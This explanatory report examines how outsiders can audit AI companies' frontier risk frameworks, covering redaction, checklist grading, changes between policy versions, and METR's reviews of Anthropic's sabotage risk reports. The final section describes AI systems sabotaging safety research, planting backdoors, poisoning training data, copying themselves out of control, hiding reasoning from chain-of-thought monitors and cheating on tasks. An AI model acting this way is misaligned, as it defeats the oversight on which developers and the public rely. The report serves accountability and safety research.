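# Auditing AI companies' risk frameworks when key contents are private, and what leaks reveal

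## What AI risk frameworks contain and which parts stay private

An AI risk framework is a company's written policy on the severe risks from its most capable models. It lists the dangerous abilities the company tests for, the level of ability at which the company will act, and the safeguards it will then apply. The risks covered are chemical and biological weapons, serious cyberattacks, AI systems that escape human control, and AI that speeds up AI research beyond what people can manage. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

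Most leading AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, publish their risk frameworks. But outsiders usually cannot see the detailed test used to decide whether a model has reached a threshold, the full results of that test, the security measures in force, the internal risk report, or the record of who decided what.

### Where the frameworks came from

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). That policy, Anthropic's, tied each level of capability to a set of required protections, and the company promised to pause if it could not put them in place before its models reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the policy research group GovAI. Anthropic has since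 rewritten that promise. OpenAI's policy came next, on 18 December 2023, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents.

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish risk frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve published frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have since drawn on them for binding rules.

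The twelve frameworks share vocabulary but differ in what they cover. All of them describe limits on how the company deploys a model, but METR found capability thresholds in only nine and conditions for halting development in eight. Seven commit to drawing out a model's full ability during testing, which matters because a test that fails to do so can make a dangerous model look harmless.

Four leading developers had no public framework as of 3 June 2026, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which experts grade nine companies for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. The four were Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral. Z.ai (under its older name, Zhipu AI) and Mistral had both signed the Seoul commitments. In early 2025, METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, already included both among the signatories that had not published a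 framework.

DeepSeek has now left that group. On 3 December 2026 it posted a policy covering cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). The company sorts each unreleased model into one of three tiers by comparing it with existing models. If a model is less capable than the strongest open-weight models (those whose files anyone may download), DeepSeek can release its weights after a safety assessment. If it matches the most capable models in the world, DeepSeek may release the weights only if the assessment shows a sufficient margin below its red lines and staff have prepared traceable internal records. DeepSeek makes this judgement separately for each danger, and it must test open-weight candidates without the protections of its own online service, according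 to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). The online document is titled a summary, and DeepSeek calls the policy an internal framework, according to the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026). DeepSeek has not promised to publish the records that the policy requires. The finding holds for Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral as of June.

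A company without a risk framework may still have tested its models. In September 2025, DIGITIMES relayed a South China Morning Post report that DeepSeek had quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks, with no details of its scope or timing. The research firm SemiAnalysis later reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese developers had released since 2021 and found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Only nine models had published results by launch. SemiAnalysis acknowledged that companies could have tested privately, and it gave no comparable count for American developers.

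### One threshold from threat to decision

Frameworks with thresholds follow roughly the same sequence. The company picks a threat, defines the ability level at which a model would make that threat serious, tests its models against that level, prepares safeguards for a model that reaches it, and has someone decide whether those safeguards suffice. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of 17 April, contains a threshold short enough to trace through these steps.

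Google DeepMind's framework covers the risk that a model helps someone develop or carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attack. The company sets its thresholds by analysing the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm and working out the minimum set of abilities a model would need. The framework names and describes the danger but leaves out the analysis of the paths. Few people would want that analysis published, because a ranked list of workable routes to a mass-casualty weapon would help people who want to build one.

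A model reaches "CBRN uplift level 1" if it gives actors with low to medium resources enough help, in certain "reference scenarios", to add expected harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. Outsiders can read this one-sentence threshold but cannot apply it with any confidence, because the entry doesn't describe the scenarios or quantify the help. Other companies leave similar gaps. Anthropic's threshold depends on whether a model can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, and OpenAI's depends on whether it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with the tools available in 2021.

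Google DeepMind runs what it calls early warning evaluations to find out how close a model is to a given capability level, adding tools and computing power to approximate what later users could get out of the model. It also sets an "alert threshold" that should be triggered before a model reaches that level. The threshold may rest on test scores, expert judgement or other information, and the framework gives no value for it. A model that triggers the threshold has not necessarily reached the level, so Google DeepMind then assesses how close it is. If it judges the model still distant and the risk acceptable, its response may include resetting the threshold. This can be reasonable, since an early test may turn out to be too easy, but outsiders who never knew the original threshold cannot tell that it has changed.

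Two kinds of safeguard follow. One protects the model's weights, the file of numbers that a thief could run without any restrictions. For this, Google DeepMind recommends "Security level 2+", a little above the second level on a scale from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The other limits misuse of the released model, and the options include training it to refuse, monitoring, patching jailbreaks (tricks that get round the refusals) and verifying users. The public therefore knows the recommended security level and the options for limiting misuse, but not which measures are in force. Google DeepMind also allows itself to treat a different level of security as adequate, for instance if it matches the protection on similar models. The company writes that it may settle the specific measures only when a model reaches the relevant capability level, so some of what is missing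 from the framework may be undecided rather than secret.

As the last step before release, an "appropriate governance function" must find the remaining risk acceptable, with the help of a safety case, which is a structured argument from evidence that the model is safe enough to deploy. The framework's governance section is a single short paragraph and does not identify this body. The Future of Life Institute likewise found it unclear who inside Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of the executives. If a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, the company aims to share information with governments, possibly including the design and results of its evaluations. A regulator might then see the private test, but the public would still have only the sentence about reference scenarios.

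### How the other leading frameworks compare

Anthropic is more open about who decides. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of 8 July, names the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, as the people who decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can choose board members. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose the risk anyway, the board and the trust must both approve.

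The evidence goes into a risk report, a periodic document in which the company argues how large the risk from its current models is. Anthropic commits to publishing one every three to six months, covering its evaluations and their results, the safeguards in place, and why it thinks the benefits justify the risk. The report exists in up to three versions. At least 200 employees receive the full text, all staff with regular clearance receive one with minimal redactions (removed passages), and the public receives a third, in which the company must disclose that each redaction exists. The policy does not specify the tests in advance. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, and when it dropped predefined tests in 2024, it explained that its most accurate ones change too often to fix beforehand.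 This is a fair point about measurement, but it leaves outsiders with no predefined standard to hold the company to.

OpenAI's main text is still its *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2025. It sets two levels, High and Critical, for each danger. OpenAI will not deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and a model at the Critical level also requires safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process. The group works from internal reports on capabilities and safeguards, while the public gets the Preparedness findings that OpenAI releases with each frontier model.

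In May 2026 OpenAI added the *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices meet Californian and European law. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) described the older Preparedness Framework as the foundation, with internal practices that go beyond the legal requirements. The company has published newer steps in blog posts. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, posted on 28 September, it gave early guidelines for documenting safety before a training run continues and said it was still working on a framework to codify them. By November it required a safety review before a model could advance from research to use by staff, and again before public release, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026). An auditor who worked from the Preparedness Framework alone would miss these additions.

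Meta's Frontier AI Framework describes catastrophes the company wants to prevent, breaks them into threat scenarios, and sets thresholds by how much a model would help someone bring a scenario about. METR quotes several scenarios from the version current in late 2025, including one in which small cells of people with low or moderate skill can consistently carry out complex biological laboratory work. The scenarios are general and name no organisms or methods, and Meta evidently thought them safe to publish. This makes it harder to argue that Google DeepMind must keep its reference scenarios out of its framework entirely, though a version detailed enough to test against might well be dangerous. The Future of Life Institute says Meta has since published more detail on how it identifies risks, but still recommended that the company establish a way to audit the framework.

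### Four questions an audit can ask

"Auditing a framework" can mean at least four things, and each needs different private material.

| Question | What public documents allow | Private material an auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Is the framework adequate? | A judgement of its scope, wording and stated safeguards | Threat analyses, test designs and pass marks, actual security measures |
| Did the company follow it? | A check that promised documents appeared on time | Dates of test runs, internal reports, sign-offs, staff reports of breaches |
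| Are the stated facts true? | Comparison with other public evidence, and tests of released models | Raw results and logs, access to unreleased models and to versions without safeguards |
| Does the evidence support the conclusion? | A check of the published argument for gaps | Full results, test conditions and transcripts, the unredacted report, internal objections |

A company may follow a weak framework exactly, or report a true test score and draw the wrong conclusion from it. Anthropic reported two lapses in a review of its first year under its policy, and the findings remain on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). One round of evaluations finished three days after the three-month deadline, and some tests left out basic techniques such as letting the model reason step by step. The delay was a breach of procedure, and an outsider would have needed the dates of the test runs to find it.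 The missing techniques affect the evidence, because a model tested without them may score below its real ability even if every reported number is correct. Anthropic had recorded that limitation in an internal report. It judged that both lapses posed minimal risk, which may be right, but the public has to rely on the company's judgment.

Anthropic's current policy assigns the questions to different reviewers. Roughly once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to check whether it did what the policy requires. This review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Separately, an outside evaluator (an independent organisation that tests the company's models or reviews its claims) judges whether the risk report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, and where the evaluator disagrees. The policy provides least for checking whether the facts are true. Neither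 review's description includes a duty to check the reported figures against the raw results, though a reviewer who doubts a figure can ask follow-up questions, and Anthropic expects to spend "some time" answering them.

The external review is also compulsory only when the report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research and is "significantly redacted", meaning that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully assess whether to agree with the conclusions. Anthropic decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. Any one of the officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust can decide whether the report is significantly redacted. The trust can also request a review at any other time.

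### The reasons for secrecy

Anthropic's policy allows it to redact risk reports for reasons that explicitly include, but are not limited to, legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and privacy. Companies and their defenders make several distinct arguments on these grounds, some of which justify more redaction than others.

Test material on weapons is the easiest to justify keeping private. A biology evaluation may include expert answers and transcripts in which a model explains a dangerous procedure, and publishing those would release the information that safeguards are meant to withhold. Publishing the questions can also spoil the test, because they may end up in the training data of later models. Neither concern applies to the number of questions, the score of human experts on the same test, the pass mark, or the fact that a model passed. Disclosing a pass does help attackers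 identify which model is worth trying to jailbreak, but companies already reveal this when they announce that a model has stronger protections.

Security concerns justify withholding configurations, locations and unrepaired weaknesses, but not the general level of protection a company claims. When Anthropic described its planned protections in October 2024, it listed more than a dozen kinds of control, including decoy model weights to catch intruders, and explained that it had balanced transparency against the need to protect sensitive details. Knowing where the decoys are would help an attacker much more than knowing that they exist. If a company has fallen short of its own stated level of protection, announcing the shortfall invites an attack. That is a reason to delay publication, but the company should still tell a regulator or an outside evaluator in confidence.

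Trade secrecy is the broadest of these grounds, and its wording is the most troublesome for an auditor. Anthropic forbids its external reviewers to disclose details such as a model's architecture, cost or size, which readers usually don't need to judge a safety claim. But the policy also protects "other confidential business information", which could cover nearly anything a company would rather not publish. Commercial value is not a plausible reason to withhold the date of a test, the office that approved a release, or the fact that a pass mark changed.

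Another worry is that disclosure would speed up rivals, since the facts needed to assess safety can be the same ones a company wants to keep secret. Google DeepMind, for example, may use information about its own progress as well as formal tests to judge whether its models are accelerating AI research. An account of which research tasks its models now do well would interest safety researchers and competitors for the same reason. Some of the detail can reasonably stay private, particularly if one thinks that a faster race is itself a danger. There is less reason to withhold the conclusion, since rivals learn little about a company's methods from a statement of whether it has crossed its threshold. Anthropic faced the same overlap internally. In July 2026, it stopped promising the full risk report to all staff with regular clearance, because some information may be "both material to our risk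 assessment and highly sensitive". Readers of a redacted report therefore cannot assume that the missing passages are unimportant.

Privacy is a good reason to remove the names of users, test participants and employees who raised concerns, but rarely a reason to remove what they found. A company can also name the office that made a decision without naming the person.

Legal privilege, which protects confidential advice between lawyer and client, is harder to dismiss because showing the advice to an outsider can forfeit the protection. Anthropic's rules for external reviewers seem to allow for this. They permit redactions needed to comply with the law or preserve the company's legal rights, but not redactions made only because material is sensitive or might leak. In American law, though, privilege covers the communication and not the underlying facts, so sending a test result to a lawyer does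 not make the result privileged.

Protecting market confidence is another motive for secrecy, though no company lists it. Experts told DIGITIMES that Chinese firms stay discreet about risk for this reason, and one of them, Sarah Sun of the AI Governance Exchange in Singapore, said American companies publish risk assessments partly to support fundraising. Commercial interests can evidently favor either secrecy or disclosure. Only someone who has read the original text can tell whether a redaction hides sensitive technical details or something embarrassing. Anthropic's policy assigns this task to external reviewers, who must report publicly whether they agree with the stated reasons for the redactions and whether any redacted passage is material to their disagreements with the company.

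## What outsiders can check in the published text

Readers without special access have only the published framework to work from. Without the company's cooperation, they can grade it against a checklist or compare it with earlier versions to see which promises have changed.

### Grading against a checklist

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the same twelve frameworks that METR had counted by that December. The researchers worked at SaferAI, which rates how well AI companies manage risk. They derived 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and sorted them into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them (including deciding how much risk is acceptable), treating them with safeguards, and governance (who decides and who checks). They scored each company on each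 criterion and published all 780 scores with the relevant passages and their reasoning, so readers can see exactly where they disagree.

A framework scores 0% on a criterion it never mentions, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, and 25% for partial treatment with few details. A score of 50% means a structured approach with important gaps, and scores of 75%, 90% and 100% mean increasing thoroughness. Firm promises ("we will") score higher than discretionary ones ("we may").

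Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. The scores are low partly because the researchers chose a demanding standard, to measure how far AI companies are from industries with decades of practice. But the field's youth doesn't fully explain the low scores, because a framework that combined the best provision any company had written for each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

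Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% on describing how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. Scores were lowest for finding unfamiliar risks, where no company scored above 10%, and for safeguards against loss of control, where the median was 6%. Every company also scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will accept. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as deaths or serious injuries in the thousands or economic losses in the hundreds of billions, but doesn't state what probability of such harm it would tolerate. Without that figure, or some substitute for it, an outsider can't tell whether the promised safeguards are strong enough.

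Two of the criteria concern audits directly. One is having an internal audit function, meaning staff who check the company's risk controls independently of the people who run them. The other is having outside reviews of the risks, the controls and the company's adherence to its framework.

| Criterion | Company | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Microsoft | 50% | Subjects the framework to "independent internal audit", but leaves unclear whether the auditors examine AI risk controls or only procedure |
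| Internal audit | G42 | 25% | Promises independent internal audits, but only of compliance with its policy |
| Internal audit | Anthropic | 25% | Mentions independent validation of its security risk assessments and internal compliance reviews, but no internal audit function |
| External audit | G42 | 90% | Promises yearly external audits of compliance, plus outside advice on its assessments where it thinks this appropriate |
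| External audit | Anthropic | 75% | Promises roughly yearly outside reviews, but only of procedure |
| External audit | OpenAI | 50% | Promises outside audits of security and, on certain conditions, outside tests of safeguards, but no audit of whether it follows the framework |
| External audit | Cohere | 25% | Mentions independent attempts to break into its systems, and adversarial testing that may include outsiders |
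| External audit | Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | 10% | Mention learning from outside experts or possibly involving them, but promise no independent audit |

Google DeepMind and xAI each scored 10% for internal audit, and the other seven companies scored 0%. For external audit, Amazon and OpenAI each scored 50%, Magic and Naver each scored 10%, and NVIDIA scored 0%.

Because the researchers published their reasoning, readers can also check the scores. G42's 90% looks generous. The researchers marked down its internal audits for covering only compliance, yet the external audits they cite have the same scope. G42 also promises a yearly external review of whether the framework is adequate, which would support a higher score, but the researchers don't mention it in their reasons for the 90%. They disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework.

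OpenAI's 50% for external audit shows how the researchers turned a framework's wording into a score. OpenAI firmly promised that third-party auditors would regularly validate its security controls. It promised outside stress tests of its safeguards only "if we deem that a deployment warrants" them and "if high quality third-party testing is available", so OpenAI decides whether a test is needed and whether anyone is good enough to run it. The researchers found no commitment to an external audit of OpenAI's adherence to the framework or of the quality of its risk assessments, and no description of the access auditors would get.

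OpenAI scored 0% on internal audit and 50% on external audit. The two criteria carry equal weight, so its combined audit score is 25%. Audit makes up a fifth of the governance score, and governance a quarter of the total. OpenAI's promises on external audit therefore contribute 0.50 × 0.50 × 0.20 × 0.25, or 1.25 percentage points, to its overall 33%. If the researchers had rated those promises one step higher, at 75%, the total would have risen by about 0.6 points. Two such changes would roughly close the gap with Anthropic, so the order of the top two means little. The gap between either company and Cohere is much harder to attribute to small differences in rating.

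### Comparing versions of one document

A grade describes a framework at one moment, but comparing versions can reveal that a company has dropped a promise or made it vaguer. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework named three councils. Version 3.0 replaced them with an "appropriate governance function", which must accept the remaining risk before the company releases a model. Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind also loosened its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The earlier text gave an example of the acceleration, twice the rate of 2020–2024, while the later one referred only to "historical rates". xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to outside testing of its safeguards. The researchers found no clear justification for these changes. Such changes are also easy to miss, because the study's own summary of Google DeepMind's strengths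 still praises the company for the three councils.

Anthropic's treatment of its fourth safety level is harder to judge. The company's AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, originally matched stages of capability with the protections they required. In September 2023, Anthropic promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons. The same day, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the policy then in force did not define ASL-4.

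An Anthropic spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated". In October 2024, seven months before the release, the company had redefined the levels as increasingly strict sets of safeguards, and it no longer had to define the next set in advance. The main version history on its website did not mention the dropped promise, but a marked-up copy linked from the same page discussed it, and Obsolete amended its article to say so. After publication, Anthropic added that its current policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the company had originally promised to specify "warning sign evaluations" as well, before it trained any ASL-3 model.

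Outsiders can settle much of this dispute from the published documents. The policy in force at the release was Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), and Stelling and colleagues found that it set neither a security standard nor a deployment standard for ASL-4. Anthropic had therefore described the abilities that would call for ASL-4 but not the protections, so it had not kept the 2023 promise as first written. It had also withdrawn that promise well before it fell due. The change got so little prominence that "quietly" is a fair description, but Anthropic made it in a document anyone could read.

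Outsiders can't tell from the published texts why Anthropic changed its mind. It may have found that defining a distant safety level was premature, or it may have expected to need ASL-3 soon, before its definition of ASL-4 was ready. The spokesperson said that the board approves every change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but an outsider would need the record of those discussions to choose between the explanations.

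Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework took effect on 14 May 2025, about a week before Opus 4 came out. Around then, according to Stelling and colleagues, Anthropic weakened the standard of protection against insiders that ASL-3 security had to meet, and gave no justification. Anthropic must have known by then that it was about to release a model under that standard. Given the timing, one might suspect that it lowered the requirement because it could not meet it, though only its security records could confirm this.

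### Version 3 and the promise to pause

In version 2.2, Anthropic still described its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. But the policy already included an exception under which Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" for its own models if another developer reached dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards.

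Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, went much further and removed the promise to pause unilaterally. According to the blogger thezvi's critical analysis, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic now commits to holding back only while it is ahead of its competitors. If competitors have strong safety measures, it plans at least to match them. For future models, it has replaced fixed safety levels with a requirement for a strong argument that the risk is under control. It also separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should have to do.

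Anthropic's main reason is that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others continued without them, this "could result in a world that is less safe", presumably because less careful developers would take the lead. In its announcement, Anthropic also said that the revision would reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Stelling and colleagues credit the company with explaining itself at length and contrast this with the unexplained changes at Google DeepMind and xAI.

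The blogger thezvi sees the new text as a plan of action with almost no meaningful commitments about releases. Anthropic has to make a strong argument for safety, but it also judges that argument, and thezvi thinks a company that badly wants to release a model can usually convince itself. Thezvi also objects that people had relied on the old promise when making important decisions, and worries that Anthropic will stop maintaining the practical ability to pause. GovAI is more sympathetic. It thinks being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow, but it fears that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. It also notes that the new risk reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

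Who is right depends partly on whether Anthropic would ever have paused alone under the old policy. If not, the promise gave false comfort and the revision is more honest. If so, the revision removed a real constraint. Outsiders can't determine which is true from the wording of the two versions, but they can see that the new commitment is harder to audit. Checking the old one required private facts about Anthropic's models and safeguards. Checking whether Anthropic is far enough ahead that the new one requires it to pause also takes knowledge of its competitors' unreleased models and their safeguards.

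The change would barely affect a checklist score. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 at 50% for its policy on pausing, which accounts for about 1.6 of Anthropic's 34 points under their weights. They gave the study's only 100% to Anthropic's testing schedule, because the company had tied it to both fixed intervals and increases in computing power. According to thezvi, version 3 also dropped the computing-power trigger. Outsiders can find each of these losses by comparing versions, and Anthropic makes this easier by posting its old policies with marked-up copies.

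### Wording and conduct

A well-written framework can earn a high score even if the company does little to support it. Microsoft's 50% for internal audit rests on one sentence about its general corporate governance. G42 received its 90% for promising annual external audits, and the researchers did not check whether any had taken place. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they looked for the presence of a process and not its quality, so a company could set its thresholds too high, or hire auditors with too little expertise, and keep its score. They also suggest that companies outside the frontier may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out.

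A low score can be equally misleading. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon scored 0% for internal audit because their frameworks don't mention one, but the companies may still have auditors. Some of the vagueness may also come from cautious lawyers. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, which is a reason to replace "will" with "may" even if the company's practices don't change. The researchers accept that detailed promises create legal exposure, but argue that this exposure is the accountability a framework should provide. This is a good argument if a framework is a promise to the public, but a weaker one if it is mainly a working plan that staff need to revise as they learn. The researchers themselves conclude that current frameworks work better as plans of this kind than as public promises.

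Graders who look beyond the framework can reach very different results. Stelling and colleagues scored Meta above Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%, because Meta's text contains more explicit commitments. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also counts evidence such as research and reports on individual models, gave Google DeepMind the same 20% but Meta only 5%.

Published text can expose a breach when the company has promised to publish something. xAI had committed in its framework to share the results of its evaluations, but in July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results. Anyone could see that the card was missing, but outsiders can't see a skipped test or a missing internal approval. They can therefore use published text to judge partly whether a framework is adequate, and to judge whether the company followed it only where the promised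 action was itself public. They can't use it to settle the other two of the four audit questions, which are about facts and evidence.

An outside evaluator with access to a company's test results could check more, if it were free to report what it found. None of the twelve companies had promised in its framework to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference, so all twelve scored 0% on this criterion.

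## METR's reviews of Anthropic's redacted misalignment reports

Anthropic has three times let METR read a fuller version of a misalignment report than the public gets and then publish an opinion of it, although Anthropic has not promised outside evaluators any freedom to report. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims or behaves in ways its developers did not intend. In each report, Anthropic argued that misalignment in its models was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR agreed all three times, but by October 2026 it had much less confidence in the evidence than it had a year earlier.

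| | Pilot report, October 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6 report, March 2026 | August 2026 risk report, reviewed in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main models | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" |
| What METR saw | Unredacted report, internal review, sample test data, written and spoken answers | Unredacted report, internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Internal version of the report only |
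| Anthropic's power over METR's review | Could check it for confidential information | Could redact it or veto publication | Could redact it or veto publication |
| Effect on METR's text | No changes | One minor issue reworded to reveal less | No redactions, some minor edits |
| METR's view of the risk | Low | Very low but not negligible | Low, as a best guess |

### The 2025 pilot and a corrected answer

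Anthropic described the first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), as practice for duties it might later have under its own policy. The report assessed "sabotage risk", the risk that a model acting on its own contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might do deliberately poor work on safety research, hide backdoors in code, poison the training data of later models, or copy itself out of the company's control. Anthropic argued that the risk was very low because Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next.

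According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the review began on 20 August, when Anthropic gave a small METR team the draft report with its proposed redactions. Anthropic also provided a draft review by an internal team, sample data from its misbehaviour tests, and the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 had not reached the company's next autonomy threshold. It let METR speak to Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, which had tested an early version of the model.

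METR then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that the safety argument depended on. These included that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would silently reduce its measured abilities, and that it had told METR about every tool or technique that would make the model substantially more capable. METR published the checklist but could not publish the answers, or even say which assumptions Anthropic had confirmed. To check the answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers and let METR contact other staff privately. By the time it published, METR had managed to interview one person, who did not substantially contradict the company. One interview is weak evidence, but the method is good because it lets employees correct their employer without leaking anything.

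Anthropic had to correct at least one of its answers to METR. Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors read this "chain of thought" for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to hide the bad reasoning instead of dropping it. Anthropic first told METR that it had put negligible training pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR later attributed the original answer to miscommunication inside the company. A year later, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the August 2026 report also covered the exposure of the models' reasoning to grading pressure.

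This is the pilot's best evidence that outside review can improve a company's account of itself. But the error came to light because METR asked a good question and Anthropic investigated and reported an answer that weakened its own case, not because METR found the error in a document.

METR found Anthropic's redactions small and, on balance, justified. They covered how the company filters training data, how it trains its models, how the models differ from one another, and the state of its internal research. One redacted subject mattered to METR's assessment, namely Anthropic's evidence for its claim that Opus 4 could not be dramatically more capable than an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Part of that evidence was an estimate of "effective compute", a measure of training computation that accounts for improved methods. METR recommended that Anthropic at least summarise the evidence, so the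 final public report discloses that Anthropic gave METR an estimate and adds some detail on the difference between Opus 4 and 4.1. The estimate is still private, and METR could not directly verify it.

METR concluded that the evidence was rigorous enough to support Anthropic's main conclusion. METR's main concern was that Opus 4 might engage in "instinctual" misaligned reasoning, which the model would never need to write down and the tests might therefore miss. METR thought this unlikely, partly because Opus 4 was not very capable. The published review listed nine minor and three significant issues, down from 17 and six in an earlier draft, largely because Anthropic had fixed many of the problems.

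### Four tests applied to five redactions

METR used the same four tests of a redaction in the pilot and in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6:

- **Scope:** what kind of material the company removed, and how much.
- **Justification:** whether METR agrees with the reasons the company gives in public.
- **Balance:** whether the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency.
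- **Materiality:** whether any removed passage matters to METR's own disagreements with the report.

Anthropic had removed five passages from the Opus 4.6 report and marked each with a footnote. METR confirmed the number of passages and discussed their labels, but did not describe what each was about. This gave readers less information than the pilot, in which METR had listed the subjects of the redactions.

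Anthropic justified four of the redactions as "intellectual property protection" and the fifth as "public safety reasons". METR called the four labels appropriate, but added that one of the passages contained no intellectual property and was accurately described as "commercially sensitive". Commercial sensitivity is a looser ground for redaction because it could cover a safety weakness that customers would dislike, but METR did not indicate that this passage described one. METR also thought "public safety and operational security reasons" would be a better label for the fifth passage, which suggests that publishing it would have exposed something about Anthropic's own defences as well as endangering the public.

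On balance, METR thought that disclosing any of the five passages would have some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. But it said Anthropic could release some information from one passage with little downside. METR didn't identify the passage, so outsiders can't ask for that information.

METR reported that the redacted information did not have a large influence on its conclusions. This is the finding readers most need, because it means they can follow most of METR's reasoning from the public text. However, the materiality test as worded covers only passages that bear on a disagreement, and hidden evidence can also be the reason a reviewer agrees. In the pilot, for example, the hidden effective-compute estimate supported METR's view that Opus 4 was not much more capable than its predecessor. METR disclosed this, but a reviewer who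 applied the test literally could have left it out.

All four tests also apply only to text that Anthropic wrote in the report and then removed. Through private correspondence, METR learned various other facts that Anthropic never put in the report, but it did not review whether leaving each one out was appropriate. The public can't see these omissions because, unlike redactions, they aren't marked with a footnote.

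### What private answers changed

METR's correspondence with Anthropic evidently mattered more than the redacted text. Where METR notes that nonpublic evidence changed its view of a particular issue in the Opus 4.6 report, that evidence came from Anthropic's answers to its questions.

One example concerns the environments in which Anthropic trains its models. Each environment is a task with automatic scoring, and a badly designed one might reward a model for seeking power. Anthropic had scanned its environments for such incentives, but METR thought the report gave too little information about the results. METR rated this a significant issue, meaning that it introduced meaningful uncertainty into part of the argument. Anthropic then privately shared more about the results, the human checks on them and some additional scans, and METR downgraded the issue to minor.

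The same answers also showed that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the environments. This would hardly matter if the failures were random, but if the scan tended to fail on unusual or complicated environments, the ones it missed might be the most important to check. Anthropic had people do a basic review of the unscanned environments, which did not seem more worrying than the rest. METR said this substantially reduced its uncertainty. The risk report did not contain the 4% figure, so the public knows about the failure only because METR asked about the scan and published the figure.

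Anthropic's answers settled other issues without giving the public the full facts. METR had wanted more analysis of why Opus 4.6 refused to help with safety research less often than earlier models. Anthropic explained the cause in private, and METR dropped the issue without repeating the explanation. METR had also asked whether the model reasons openly about cheating when it cheats on impossible tasks. Anthropic replied that it generally does, and METR dropped that issue too, but readers can't see the transcripts behind the answer.

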